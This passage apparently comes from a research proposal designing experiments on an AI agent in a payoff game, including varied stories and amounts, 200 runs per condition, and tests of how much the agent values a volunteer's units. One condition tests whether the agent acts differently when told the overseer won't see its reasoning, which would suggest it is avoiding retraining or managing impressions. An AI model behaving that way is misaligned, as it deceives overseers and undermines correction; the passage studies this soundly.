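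In another condition, the researchers should tell the agent that they will read its reasoning later but the overseer won't. This should make no difference to an agent that wants only the units. If it does, the agent may be trying to avoid retraining or make a good impression, and the researchers should be less confident in the other three results as well.

Becker's theorem is probably in language models' training data, so the researchers should use different stories and multiply all the amounts by an awkward number such as 7. They should also ask the agent, in separate conversations, to work out what it would end up with, which would help distinguish an agent that makes arithmetic mistakes from one that understands the payoffs and chooses something else. With 200 runs in each condition, chance alone would rarely move a measured rate by more than about 7 percentage points.

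If the uninstructed agent refrains in every condition, the researchers can then measure how much it cares about the volunteer. They could start the agent with 60 units, so that it has no gift to lose, keep the volunteer's loss at 15, and raise the agent's gain. If it begins to act once the gain passes 30, it behaves as though the volunteer's units count for twice as much as its own. If it still refuses a gain of a million, it may have a firm rule against harming people, or it may have realized that the experimenters wouldn't really give it that many units.
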